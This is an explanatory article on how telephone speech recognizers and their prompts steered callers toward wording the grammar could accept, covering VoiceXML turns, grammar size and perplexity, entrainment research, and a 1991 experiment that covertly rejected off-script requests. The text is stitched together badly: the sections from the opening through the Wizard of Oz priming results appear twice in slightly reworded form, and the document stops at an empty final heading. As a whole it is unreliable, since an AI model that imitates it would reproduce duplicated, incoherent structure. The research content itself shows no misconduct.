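# How telephone speech systems steered callers toward words the recognizer could understand

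## Why the caller's choice of words mattered to a speech recognizer

A telephone speech system answers a call, asks questions in a recorded or synthetic voice, and acts on what the caller says back. Telephone companies began using such systems with the general public around the end of the 1980s, mostly for small jobs such as finding out whether someone would accept a collect call (one that the person answering pays for). Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, put the number of callers using automated operator services at hundreds of millions a year.

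A recognizer, or automatic speech recognition, is software that turns speech into words. On the telephone it had to deal with noisy lines, cheap handsets and untrained callers, so engineers limited it to a few words at each point in the call. Callers were usually understood if they kept to those words, but not if they used others, however clearly they spoke.

Designers could either let the program accept more kinds of phrasing or get people to use fewer, two options that the researcher Elizabeth Zoltan-Ford laid out in 1991. Designers of telephone services often chose the second, and they were open about it. Where the technology could not handle ordinary conversation, Kamm wrote in *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* (1994), the main job of the interface was to "induce the user to modify his/her behavior". Kamm regarded this as a short-term fix until recognizers improved.

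### One turn of a call

A drinks order near the start of W3C's *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004) illustrates how a turn works. W3C issues web standards, and VoiceXML is its standard language for writing telephone services. The system plays a prompt asking whether the caller would like coffee, tea, milk, or nothing. The prompt comes with a grammar, which is the set of words and phrases the recognizer will accept at that point, and a field, which is an empty slot named "drink". When the caller speaks, the recognizer compares the sound with the entries in the grammar and returns the best match if it is good enough. The program then puts the item it needs, such as "tea", into the slot and moves on.

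In W3C's sample call, the caller answers a question about drinks by asking for orange juice. The system plays a message that it did not understand and repeats the question, and the caller settles for tea. Orange juice is an ordinary answer, but the grammar did not contain it, so a clearer phone line would have made no difference. Developers call this a "nomatch", which Microsoft's *nomatch element* page defines as input that the recognizer does not recognize as part of the active grammar.

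Systems with larger vocabularies replaced the fixed list with a language model, which estimated how probable each word was given the words around it. Developers usually took these estimates from a collection of sample sentences. The recognizer used both the sound and the probabilities to rank possible strings of words, and another program then had to extract the item it needed from the top-ranked string. Callers could now use an unusual phrase, though it was less likely to be recognized than a common one, and the system still could not recognize a word missing from its vocabulary.

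The last step is confirmation, which designers did not always include. Kamm advised them to consider the consequences of a mistake. A voice dialer that misrecognizes a name may charge the caller for a call to a stranger, so it should confirm the name before dialing. A stock-price service at Bell Northern Research played the price of whichever stock it had recognized, and left the caller to say "Incorrect stock" if it was the wrong one. Confirmation also adds another turn with another grammar, and callers asked a yes-or-no question about their last command often repeated the command instead of saying yes or no.

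### What unexpected wording did to a call

*Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers* (Hone and Baber, 2001) describes several ways recognizers fail. In a rejection, the caller says a valid word and the recognizer returns nothing. In a substitution, it returns a different valid word, and in an insertion, it turns a stray noise into a word. All of these errors can happen to callers who do exactly as they should. A caller who uses words outside the grammar is worse off because the recognizer has no correct match to choose. The best outcome is then a rejection, since after a substitution the system may carry on with an item the caller never mentioned.

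Kamm gives the record of one such call. A company had its employees speak an authorization code before making long-distance calls, and the recognizer could handle only single digits with pauses between them. The prompt asked for the authorization number but didn't mention pauses. A woman began "231 sixty-", and the system interrupted and asked her to repeat. She said it again, louder, as "231 sixty-one hundred". The system said "four", presumably to confirm a digit, though she hadn't said "four", and asked her to repeat. She asked how many times it wanted her to repeat it and hung up. Speaking louder made sense as a way to help a human listener who had missed something, but it couldn't help the recognizer, and the system never told her to say single digits with pauses between them.

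Designers cannot easily avoid such calls by guessing in advance what people will say. Brennan (1996) explains why in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, drawing on experiments by Furnas and colleagues on the names people give to computer commands. The chance that two people would produce the same term for the same command was between 7 and 18 percent. To get rid of a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Allowing as many as 20 synonyms for a command raised the figure only to about 80 percent, and it also made the words ambiguous. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 percent of the time. Whole sentences vary far more. One group working on a database program listed 7,000 ways to ask, using only common words, about programmers who work for department managers.

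### The cost of a larger grammar

Adding every likely phrase to the grammar can make recognition less accurate, because each addition gives the recognizer one more thing to confuse with the phrases already there. Hone and Baber give the example of the digit 0, which British callers may call "oh", "nought" or "zero". A recognizer does better if it accepts only "zero", because "oh" and "nought" are easy to mistake for other digits. Accepting all three accommodates more callers but may make recognition less reliable for those who say "zero".

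Researchers measure the difficulty of a recognition task by its perplexity, which is roughly the average number of words that could come next at each point in the grammar. A choice between yes and no has a perplexity of 2. Cohen and Oviatt report that word accuracy generally falls as perplexity rises. Most commercial vendors in the early 1990s advertised accuracy above 95 percent for tasks with a perplexity of around 10. That figure is a poor guide to accuracy when callers can say anything.

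To compare the two remedies, suppose that 100 people call a service, 70 of them answer in words the grammar contains, and the recognizer gets 95 percent of those answers right. On average, the system understands 66.5 callers. If the designer rewrites the question as a directed prompt, which names the acceptable answers or asks for one specific item, 90 callers answer within the grammar. The designer could instead keep the question and enlarge the grammar to cover what 90 callers say, but this lowers accuracy to 88 percent.

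| Fictitious case | Callers within the grammar | Accuracy on their answers | Callers understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and grammar | 70 | 95% | 66.5 |
| Directed prompt, same grammar | 90 | 95% | 85.5 |
| Same question, larger grammar | 90 | 88% | 79.2 |

The larger grammar is still better than making no change, and would be until accuracy fell below about 74 percent. But the system now understands fewer of the callers who were already answering correctly, 61.6 of the original 70 instead of 66.5. It also understands 17.6 of the 20 newly covered callers, which more than makes up for the loss. The directed prompt avoids this loss because it leaves the recognizer and its grammar unchanged.

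The numbers depend on 20 of the 30 callers using the permitted words, which is optimistic. People stray from the permitted words even when they can see them. Hone and Baber had 22 people use a speech-driven cash machine that displayed every valid command on its screen. Each person had already spoken the whole vocabulary several times to train the recognizer, but 15 of them still said something the machine could not accept at that point. Some added "pounds" to the amount, and some shortened "order statement" to "statement".

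The narrowest grammar is not necessarily the best. Hone and Baber describe an experiment by Murray, Jones and Frankish with three classes of words. Requiring the classes to come in a fixed order improved recognition compared with having no rules about order, but overall performance got worse because people kept breaking the rule. A looser rule about order worked best.

Engineers also made recognizers more tolerant of extra words through word spotting, in which the recognizer picks a few known words out of a longer utterance and ignores the rest, so that "yes, I suppose so" can count as "yes". This helps many callers, but only when the key words alone determine the meaning. For example, a bank customer who wants to move £100 out of a current account and into savings may use the same key words as one who wants to move it the other way.

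### Prompts and who leads the conversation

An open prompt, such as "How may I help you?", leaves the wording to the caller, unlike a directed prompt. Companies later compared the two on live calls. Hone and Baber compared them in a laboratory, where callers to a home banking service heard either a spoken menu of commands or a question such as "what service do you require?" The menu led to fewer errors, and people rated it easier to use.

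Naming the acceptable words helps most when callers would want to use those words anyway. Kamm recounts that some early banking services had callers say "1" for checking and "2" for savings. Designers had carried this wording over from keypad services, probably because the recognizers they could buy came with little ready-made vocabulary beyond digits. Asking "Do you want your account balance for checking or savings?" is just as directive and much easier to answer.

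Prompts are closely tied to initiative, meaning who decides what the conversation covers next. Under system initiative, the system asks each question and the caller only answers. Under user initiative, the caller leads. Mixed initiative allows both. In VoiceXML, the difference depends on which grammars are active. A system-led service activates only the grammar for the current question. A mixed-initiative service keeps others active as well, which lets a caller change topic or give two items in one answer but also gives the recognizer more candidates to choose between. The designer can still use prompts to steer what callers say. Microsoft's *Lesson 10 -- Mixed Initiative Forms* describes a weather service that asks for a city and state together and, if it cannot match the answer, gives the caller an example to copy, "Los Angeles, California", without stating a rule.

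### Why callers repeat the system's words

People copy wording in this way without being asked to. *Entrainment* is the tendency of people in conversation to adopt each other's words and manner of speaking. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) traces entrainment in talk with machines back to the early studies of human-machine dialogue. A *prime* is a word or sentence form that the system uses and the caller may then repeat, and *priming* is the effect of hearing it. *Shaping* is more forceful. It changes how people phrase their requests through feedback, especially by rejecting or correcting phrasing the system cannot use.

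Psychologists disagree about why people repeat each other. Brennan and Herbert Clark argued in 1996 that two people who settle on a name for something have made a temporary agreement, or "conceptual pact", about how to describe it. In their experiments, pairs of people who could not see each other arranged matching sets of picture cards. When the set contained several dogs, they needed a fuller description than "dog". Later the set had only one dog, so "dog" would have been enough, but people kept the longer description 46 to 52 percent of the time at their first chance to shorten it. They were more likely to keep it if they had used it over more rounds, and more likely to drop it with a new partner, who had not made the agreement with them.

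The rival account doesn't require speakers to agree on their words. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, argue that hearing a word or sentence form activates it in the listener's mind, making the listener more likely to use it next. They describe the process as automatic and essentially effortless. Some of their best evidence concerns choices that make no difference to meaning. Dutch shopkeepers tended to answer "At what time do you close?" with "At five o'clock", and "What time do you close?" with "Five o'clock". It is hard to see what the two speakers would be agreeing on. The effect of a new partner fits the pact account better, although Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, mention a suggestion that ordinary memory could produce it, because the partner's presence reminds the speaker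 of the words.

Brennan and other colleagues tested this in Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays part or all of a system that participants believe is a machine. Participants asked questions about a small database. If someone asked which college Aida attended, the system sometimes answered using "school" without comment, and sometimes asked first whether "college" meant "school". In spoken interaction, people switched to the system's word 58 percent of the time when it answered without comment and 88 percent of the time when it asked first. The 58 percent is more surprising, because the system had understood the original word and people had no need to change it.

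The same experiments varied the delay before people referred to the item again. Brennan reasoned that if repetition came only from automatic priming, it should appear immediately and then disappear. Overall, people in the speech study adopted the system's word 87 percent of the time immediately and 59 percent of the time after talking about other things. The effect weakened but persisted, which suggests to me that neither account fully explains it.

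## Why the caller's choice of words mattered to a speech recognizer

A telephone speech system answers a call, asks questions in a recorded or synthetic voice, and acts on what the caller says back. Telephone companies began using these systems with the general public around the end of the 1980s, mostly for small jobs such as finding out whether someone would accept a collect call (one that the person answering pays for). Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, put the number of callers using automated operator services at hundreds of millions a year.

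The recognizer, also called automatic speech recognition, is the software that turns speech into words. On the telephone, it had to work with noisy lines, cheap handsets and callers with little or no training, so engineers limited it to a few words at any one point in the call. It usually worked for callers who kept to those words but often failed for those who used others, however clearly they spoke.

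In 1991 the researcher Elizabeth Zoltan-Ford described two solutions, which were either to let the program accept more kinds of phrasing or to get people to use fewer. Designers of telephone services often took the second approach, and did so openly. Kamm wrote in *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* (1994) that where the technology could not handle ordinary conversation, the main job of the interface was to "induce the user to modify his/her behavior". Kamm regarded this as a short-term fix until recognizers improved.

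### One turn of a call

*Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), from the web standards body W3C, defines a standard language for writing telephone services. A drinks order near its start illustrates how a turn works. The system plays a prompt asking whether the caller would like coffee, tea, milk, or nothing. The prompt is accompanied by a grammar, which is the set of words and phrases the recognizer can accept at that point, and a field, which is an empty slot named "drink". When the caller speaks, the recognizer compares the sound with the entries in the grammar and returns the best match if any match is good enough. The program then puts the item it needs, such as "tea", into the slot and moves on.

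In the sample call, the caller first asks for orange juice. The system plays a message that it did not understand and repeats the question, and the caller settles for tea. Orange juice is an ordinary answer to a question about drinks, but the grammar did not contain it, so a clearer line would have made no difference. Developers call this event a "nomatch", which Microsoft's *nomatch element* page defines as input that the recognizer does not recognize as part of the active grammar.

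Systems with larger vocabularies replaced the fixed list with a language model, which estimated how probable each word was given the words around it. Developers usually derived these probabilities from sample sentences. The recognizer used both the sound and the probabilities to rank possible strings of words, and returned the highest-ranking one. Another program then had to extract the item it needed from that string. The recognizer could now return an unusual phrase, but it favored more probable ones, and it still could not recognize a word missing from its vocabulary.

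The last step is confirmation, which designers did not always include. Kamm advised them to consider the consequences of a mistake. A voice dialer that mishears a name may charge the caller for a call to a stranger, so it should confirm the name before dialing. A prototype stock-price service at Bell Northern Research played the price of whichever stock it had recognized and left the caller to say "Incorrect stock" if it was wrong. The drawback of confirmation is that it adds another exchange, in which the recognizer expects a different set of words. Callers who heard a yes-or-no question about their last command often repeated the command instead of saying yes or no.

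### What unexpected wording did to a call

Hone and Baber (2001), in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, describe several kinds of recognizer error. In a rejection, the caller says a valid word and the recognizer returns nothing. In a substitution, it returns a different valid word, and in an insertion, it turns a stray noise into a word. These errors can happen even when callers do everything right. When a caller uses a word outside the grammar, the recognizer cannot get it right, because the word is not among the candidates. At best, the recognizer returns nothing. Otherwise it returns some other word, and the system may carry on with an item the caller never mentioned.

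Kamm describes a failed call to a company system that required employees to speak an authorization code before making long-distance calls. The recognizer could handle only single digits with pauses between them, but the prompt asked for the authorization number without mentioning pauses. A woman began "231 sixty-", and the system interrupted and asked her to repeat. She said more loudly, "231 sixty-one hundred". The system said "four", presumably to confirm a digit, although she had not said four, and asked her to repeat again. She asked how many times it wanted her to repeat the number and hung up. Speaking louder would have been sensible with a human listener, but it could not help here because volume was not the problem, and the system never explained that she needed to say single digits with pauses between them.

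Designers can't easily avoid such calls by guessing in advance what people will say. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) cites experiments by Furnas and colleagues on the names people give to computer commands. The chance that two people would produce the same term for the same command was between 7 and 18 percent. To get rid of a file, for example, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Allowing as many as 20 synonyms for a command raised the figure only to about 80 percent, and it also created ambiguity. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15 percent of the time. Whole sentences vary far more. One group working on a database program listed 7,000 ways to ask about programmers who work for department managers, using only common words.

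### The cost of a larger grammar

Adding every likely phrase to the grammar can cause errors, because each addition gives the recognizer one more phrase to confuse with those already there. Hone and Baber give the example of the digit 0, which callers may pronounce as "oh", "nought" or "zero". "Oh" and "nought" are easy to mistake for other digits, so a recognizer does better if it accepts only "zero". Accepting all three may make errors more likely even for callers who say "zero", who lose nothing if the other two are excluded.

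Researchers measure the difficulty of a recognition task by its perplexity, roughly the average number of words that could come next at each point in the grammar. A choice between yes and no has a perplexity of 2. Cohen and Oviatt report that word accuracy generally falls as perplexity rises. Most commercial vendors in the early 1990s advertised accuracy above 95 percent for tasks with a perplexity of around 10, but that figure is a poor guide to accuracy when callers can say anything.

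A hypothetical service shows how the two remedies compare. Suppose 100 people call, 70 of them answer in words the grammar contains, and the recognizer gets 95 percent of those answers right. The system then understands 66.5 callers on average. The designer could rewrite the question as a directed prompt, which names the acceptable answers or asks for one specific item, so that 90 callers answer within the grammar. Or the designer could keep the question and enlarge the grammar to cover what 90 callers say, which lowers accuracy to 88 percent.

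| Fictitious case | Callers within the grammar | Accuracy on their answers | Callers understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and grammar | 70 | 95% | 66.5 |
| Directed prompt, same grammar | 90 | 95% | 85.5 |
| Same question, larger grammar | 90 | 88% | 79.2 |

The larger grammar is still better than doing nothing, and would be until accuracy fell below about 74 percent. But it makes recognition less accurate for the 70 callers who were already answering correctly. The system used to understand 66.5 of them and now understands 61.6. The 20 newly covered callers add 17.6, which more than makes up for the loss. The directed prompt avoids this loss because it leaves the recognizer and its grammar unchanged.

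The figures depend on 20 of the 30 callers using the permitted words, which is a lot to assume. People stray from the permitted words even when they can see them. Hone and Baber had 22 people use a speech-driven cash machine that displayed every valid command on its screen, after each person had spoken the whole vocabulary aloud several times to train the recognizer. Fifteen of them still said something the machine could not accept at that point. Some added "pounds" to the amount, and some shortened "order statement" to "statement".

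A narrower grammar can improve recognition but make overall performance worse. Hone and Baber describe an experiment by Murray, Jones and Frankish with three classes of words. When the system required the classes to come in a fixed order, recognition was better than in a version with no rules about order, but overall performance was worse because people kept breaking the rule. A looser rule about order worked best.

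Engineers also made recognizers more tolerant through word spotting, in which the recognizer picks a few known words out of a longer utterance and ignores the rest, so that "yes, I suppose so" can count as "yes". This helps many callers who add extra words, but only where the key words are enough to determine the meaning. Swapping "from" and "to" in "Transfer £100 from my current account to my savings account" leaves the key words the same but reverses the direction of the transfer.

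### Prompts and who leads the conversation

Unlike a directed prompt, an open prompt such as "How may I help you?" leaves the wording to the caller. Companies later compared the two on live calls. In Hone and Baber's own experiment, callers to a home banking service heard either a spoken menu of commands or a question such as "what service do you require?" The menu led to fewer errors, and people rated it easier to use.

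Naming the acceptable words helps most when people would want to use them anyway. Kamm recounts that some early banking services had callers say "1" for checking and "2" for savings. Designers had carried this wording over from keypad services, probably because recognizers then offered limited ready-made vocabularies. Asking "Do you want your account balance for checking or savings?" is just as directive and much easier to answer.

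The choice of prompt is closely tied to initiative, meaning who decides what the conversation covers next. Under system initiative, the system asks each question and the caller only answers. Under user initiative, the caller leads, and mixed initiative allows both. In VoiceXML, the distinction depends on which grammars are active. A system-led service activates only the grammar for the current question. A mixed-initiative service keeps others active too, which lets a caller jump to a different topic but gives the recognizer more candidates to choose between. The designer can still influence how callers phrase their answers. In Microsoft's *Lesson 10 -- Mixed Initiative Forms*, a weather service asks for a city and state together, and if it cannot match the answer, it gives the caller an example to copy instead of a rule, asking them to say something like "Los Angeles, California".

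### Why callers repeat the system's words

People also copy wording without being asked to. In conversation, they tend to adopt each other's words and manner of speaking, which is called entrainment, and *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) notes that researchers saw it in talk with machines even in early studies. A prime is a word or sentence form that the system uses and the caller may then repeat, and priming is the effect of hearing it. Shaping, which is more forceful, uses feedback to change how people phrase their requests, especially by rejecting or correcting phrasing the system cannot use.

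Psychologists disagree about why people repeat each other's words. Brennan and Herbert Clark argued in 1996 that two people who settle on a name for something have made a temporary agreement about how to describe it, which they called a conceptual pact. In their experiments, pairs of people who could not see each other arranged matching sets of picture cards. When the set contained several dogs, they needed a fuller description than "dog." The other dogs were later removed, so "dog" would have been enough, but people still used the fuller description 46 to 52 percent of the time at their first chance to shorten it. They were more likely to keep it if they had used it over more rounds, and more likely to drop it with a new partner, who had not been part of the agreement.

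In the rival account, speakers can come to use the same words without agreeing on them. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, argue that hearing a word or a sentence form activates it in the listener's mind, which makes the listener more likely to use it next. They describe this process as automatic and essentially effortless. Some of their evidence concerns choices that don't affect meaning. Dutch shopkeepers tended to answer "At what time do you close?" with "At five o'clock", and "What time do you close?" with "Five o'clock". It is hard to see what the two parties would be agreeing on. The effect of a new partner fits the pact account better, although Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, mention a suggestion that ordinary memory could produce it, because a partner's presence reminds the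 speaker of the words.

Brennan and other colleagues studied this question in Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person plays part or all of what participants take to be a machine. Participants asked questions about a small database. If someone asked which college Aida attended, the system sometimes answered using "school" without comment, and sometimes first asked whether "college" meant "school". In spoken interaction, people switched to the system's word 58 percent of the time when it used the word without comment and 88 percent of the time when it asked first. The 58 percent is more surprising, because the system had understood the original word and people had no need to change it.

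The same experiments varied the delay before people referred to the item again. Brennan reasoned that if people repeated the system's word only immediately, that would suggest automatic priming, while repeating it after a delay would suggest something more deliberate. In the speech study, people adopted the system's word 87 percent of the time immediately and 59 percent of the time after talking about other things. Because the effect weakened but persisted, it is hard to explain by either cause alone.

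Later work has not settled why people match a computer's language. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people generally match a computer more closely than another person, and that more of the matching comes from a wish to be understood. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* reports equal matching with human and computer partners, however competent the computer's voice seemed, which favors priming as the explanation. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) found that people in 1,319 conversations with the language model GPT-4o gradually moved toward its use of pronouns, though GPT-4o is so fluent that people hardly need to adapt to be understood.

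Designers didn't need to know why callers adopted a system's words to make use of the habit. Brennan advised that a system should output only terms it can also process as input. But the explanation affects how far designers can trust the method. If callers repeat a word because hearing it primed them, the system has to say it shortly before they reply. If they adapt because they think the machine is inflexible, they should do it less as machines come to seem more capable.

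### How designers measured success

The standard measure of a recognizer is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in its output divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says "leaving from downtown" and the recognizer returns "leaving downtown now", one word is missing and one is extra, so the error rate is two-thirds. But a bus information service would need only "downtown", which the recognizer got right. So designers also measured whether callers got what they called for, how long calls took, and how satisfied callers said they were.

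Higher recognition accuracy does not always bring higher completion rates or shorter calls. *Lexical and Syntactic Priming and Their Impact in Deployed Spoken Dialog Systems* (Stoyanchev and Stent, 2009) summarizes earlier comparisons between systems that accept only the item just requested and systems that let callers say more. The restrictive systems recognized speech more accurately, but the flexible ones had better completion rates and took less time.

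In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed a way to put the measures on one scale. *PARADISE* uses regression to estimate how much users' satisfaction depends on task success and on drawbacks of the dialogue, such as its length. Recognition quality belongs in this calculation because a misheard answer adds at least one turn and may make the task fail. A prompt that gets more callers to use words in the recognizer's grammar could therefore raise completion, shorten calls and improve ratings without any change to the recognizer. The ratings would also reflect any annoyance at the new prompt, which an error rate does not measure.

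## A 1991 experiment on getting people to copy a program's phrasing

Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, tested whether a program could change people's wording without giving them a list of commands. She considered two remedies. One was to make the program accept more phrasings, but she had little faith in this because there would always be another phrasing the designer had not foreseen. The other was to get people to use fewer phrasings, which she wrote could happen "overtly or covertly". The overt way was to give people a list of words they could use, but critics had objected that such lists are hard to learn because ordinary synonyms make it harder to remember which word the computer accepts.

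The covert way was to limit the program's own messages to a few words and sentence forms, in the hope that people would copy them. An earlier checkbook program gave Zoltan-Ford some reason to expect that they would. Its users phrased 78 percent of their messages as statements such as "I want to enter some cancelled checks", although people more often give computers bare commands. The program displayed long, conversational sentences, and she suspected that its users had copied the style. If example was not enough, the program could also reject any request that departed from its own phrasing. This idea came from conditioning experiments, in which psychologists got people to say more plural nouns, for instance, by rewarding them for each one. In Zoltan-Ford's version, the reward was having the request carried out.

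### How the experiment worked

The participants were 48 adults who worked in the Baltimore area, including teachers, geologists, secretaries and professional musicians. None considered themselves experienced with computers. Each played an employee in an inventory department and dealt with 30 memos from colleagues. One memo asked whether the company could cover an order for 100 packs of memo pads. Another reported that a shelf had fallen in the warehouse and broken all but one of the rust ashtrays.

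This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden experimenter read or heard each request and translated it into a command for the real inventory program. The program's response then appeared on the participant's screen. People in the speech condition wore a headset microphone connected to a box labeled COMPUVOICE III. They believed the box turned speech into a form computers could understand, but it contained colored lights and lead weights.

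Zoltan-Ford varied four things in every combination, with three people in each of the 16 conditions. People either spoke or typed. The program used familiar words, such as "change" and "display", or less common ones, such as "alter" and "retrieve". Its sentences were either conversational, as in "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?", or terse, as in "Enter, change or display product?" For the unrestricted half of the participants, the program did what they asked however they phrased it. For the restricted half, it acted only on requests that followed its own wording and sentence form.

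Nobody told the restricted group which phrasings the program would reject. Zoltan-Ford called them "unknowingly restricted" in an earlier report on the work, *Reducing Variability in Natural-Language Interactions with Computers* (1984). An on-screen introduction did warn everyone that the program might sometimes fail to understand a request, and asked them to reword it if so. But the experimenter had also told them that the equipment let people use ordinary, everyday English, which was not true for the restricted group.

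### One rejected request

A transcript from the restricted group shows how one user learned the permitted phrasing. The program displayed "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" When the user answered "Yes", it displayed "I don't understand" and repeated the question. The user then asked directly how much the company was charging for small waste paper baskets. The hidden experimenter could easily have answered, but the program displayed the same error message. On the third try the user entered "I need to retrieve an item", and the program prompted for the item's label and displayed its price. A little later the program rejected "I wish to input a new item" and accepted "I need to input an item". For the rest of the excerpt, the user began every new request with "I need to".

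The error message made this possible because it listed the three acceptable verbs every time, and "I need to" is the program's "Do you need to" rephrased as a statement. The woman in Kamm's example had no such help and had to guess how to speak an authorization code.

Zoltan-Ford's participants also had an advantage over telephone callers because there was no recognizer to make mistakes, so an error message always meant that their wording was wrong. On a real call, it might mean that the recognizer had missed a valid phrase. A caller who then tried different words would be abandoning a phrase that the grammar accepted.

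### What example did, and what rejection added

People closely matched the length of the program's messages. They averaged 4.94 words per message with the conversational program, whose messages averaged 5.125, and 3.08 words with the terse one, whose messages averaged 2.875. The effect of the program's style on length did not differ significantly between the restricted and unrestricted groups. Branigan and colleagues describe a typed study by Brennan from the same year that had similar results. People wrote longer messages at first if they believed they were writing to a person rather than a computer, but by the second half only the partner's style made a difference.

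Exact phrasing was harder to copy. Zoltan-Ford counted how often a person's first attempt at a task used both the program's vocabulary and its sentence form. About 90 percent of the restricted group's first attempts did, against 35 percent of the unrestricted group's. The gap widened over the session:

| Group and program style | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | Tasks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, terse | 82% | 97% | 97% |
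| Restricted, conversational | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Unrestricted, terse | 44% | 53% | 58% |
| Unrestricted, conversational | 22% | 18% | 18% |

When the conversational program didn't reject any input, people never got closer to its phrasing. Many said "I would like to" where the program used "want" or "need", and later explained that they normally said "would like" to other people. Speech Graffiti, a restricted spoken language that researchers later built for telephone services, also had weak results when it relied on users to follow its example.

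The 35 percent figure understates how useful the program's example was, because the standard for a match was so strict. Neither "please enter product" nor "enter" alone counted as a match for "enter product". About 78 percent of the unrestricted group's messages contained the program's verb, and most of the remaining difficulty came from synonyms such as "add". A system that used word spotting to find the verb could therefore have handled most requests without rejecting anything. A system whose grammar contained only the program's full phrases would have failed on almost two-thirds of them.

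The study had no group that worked without seeing the program's wording, so it cannot show how many people would have chosen those verbs anyway. People used the less common verbs about as readily as the familiar ones, which suggests that many were copying, since few people would naturally ask to "retrieve" the price of a waste basket. The restricted group saw the same examples as everyone else, so comparing the groups shows only how much rejection added to the effect of the examples.

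Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023), in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, included the missing group. They had 120 university students order office supplies by typing to a simulated agent. Each important item had two acceptable names, and the agent always used the less popular one, such as "sofa" instead of "couch". Students who had not seen the agent's names used them 21.7 percent of the time. The figure was 66.5 percent among students who had seen the names but whose agent accepted either name, and 76.4 percent among those whose agent rejected the more popular name.

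In that study, setting an example added 45 percentage points and rejecting other phrasings added only 10 more, whereas rejection added about 55 points in Zoltan-Ford's study. The most likely reason for the difference is how much people had to copy. People easily pick up a noun from someone else, but they have little reason to notice whether they should say "I want to" or "I would like to" until a request fails. A designer can probably rely mostly on the prompt to get callers to use a particular word, but will have to correct them to get a particular sentence.

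### What the rejections cost

The program rejected an average of 10.54 messages per restricted user, or about 18 percent of the messages they sent. Those with the conversational program had 2.78 times as many rejections as those with the terse one, or about 16 per person compared with 6. The averages suggest that one correction was often not enough. People failed on their first attempt at fewer than four of the 30 tasks, so if most of the rejections happened on those tasks, each failure led to nearly three rejected messages.

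A telephone caller would find this harder to put up with. Zoltan-Ford paid her participants, and they had a whole session to learn, while a caller may want just one account balance. Someone who calls only once would miss most of the benefit of shaping. The results for the first ten tasks are therefore a better guide to telephone services than the overall 90 percent, though even those results include some practice.

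Restricted users also tended to break a request into smaller parts. To change a stock record, they would often enter "Change product" and wait for the program to prompt them for the product, the detail and the new value. Unrestricted users more often put everything into one message, such as a request to set the stock of steno notebooks to zero. Both groups could use either method, but after a few rejections it was probably safer to let the program ask the questions, so restricted users moved toward system initiative.

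Zoltan-Ford found no difference between speech and typing in how much people copied the program's phrasing or how well rejection worked. With 24 people in each group, she could have missed a modest difference. A bigger problem for applying the result to telephones is that all participants read the program's messages on a screen. They could look back at the acceptable words while composing a request, but a caller hears a prompt once and has to remember it.

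In the later tasks, people who spoke looked up nearly twice as many inventory records as those who typed, although the memos did not require it. Interviews suggested that the people who spoke were no less confident that the computer had understood them, and that they kept checking because asking took so little effort.

### Whether people minded

Participants filled out a questionnaire about computers in general before the session and one about the system they had just used afterward. Both used 15 scales, such as easy to difficult and calming to anxiety-provoking. The second set of ratings was more positive on 12 of the scales and not significantly different on the other three. Some of the improvement may mean only that people liked this program better than they expected to like a computer.

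The restricted and unrestricted groups differed on two scales, satisfaction and flexibility. Unrestricted users gave higher ratings on both after the session than before it, while restricted users did not. Restricted users remained slightly satisfied, so the rejections did not make them think worse of computers.

In interviews, the restricted users said they had not felt hampered. Some said that computers have smaller vocabularies than people do, and that users have to learn how to communicate with them, as they would with another person. They also found the error messages polite. But they had no way of knowing that other participants were using a version that accepted almost anything. Unrestricted users said they were pleasantly surprised when the program understood words it had not used.

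Zoltan-Ford still recommended shaping. She advised designers to word a program's output consistently, preferably in terse verb-noun phrases, and to write non-threatening error messages that repeated the words the program could understand. She also acknowledged that the key to greater satisfaction was a program that could handle more variety. These positions are compatible if such a program did not yet exist, and shaping was a reasonable way to make a limited program usable. Her earlier dismissal of programming for variety is harder to reconcile with the satisfaction ratings, because the people who experienced something like it liked it more.

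GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a large American telephone company, provided the study's funding and equipment. A telephone company would benefit from evidence that customers could adapt to inexpensive technology, though the satisfaction result was not especially convenient for it. The study's size is a greater concern, because each of the 16 conditions, such as terse output with unfamiliar words and spoken requests, had only three people, too few to establish much about any one condition. The main result is more reliable because it compares 24 restricted users with 24 unrestricted ones, and the difference was very large.

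### Correcting a word without refusing the request

A system can draw attention to its preferred word without making the user start again. In the exchange about Aida's college that Brennan studied, the system answered the original question as soon as the user confirmed that "college" meant "school". Asking users to confirm the word had a bigger effect in typing than in speech. People who typed adopted the system's word 94 percent of the time after such a question, compared with 37 percent when the system used the word without comment.

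A delay before the next mention also made people less likely to adopt a word that the system had introduced without comment, reducing adoption by 38 percentage points in speech and 19 in typing. Brennan cautioned against reading much into the difference because the speech and typing results came from separate experiments, although the tasks were nearly identical and all the participants were students at the same university. If the difference is real, telephone designers should put the words they want in the question the caller is about to answer, since callers may be less likely to use words they heard only at the start of the call.

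Brennan also proposed a way for the system to do some of the adapting. The recognizer could start with a large vocabulary so that callers could use their own terms, and the system could ask about any that were unclear. As the caller and system settled on names for things, the recognizer could narrow its vocabulary to those names. This would use people's tendency to form conceptual pacts without always making callers adopt the system's words. Brennan suggested trying this but did not test it. The National Science Foundation and Apple supported her research.

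### Answers that reuse the question

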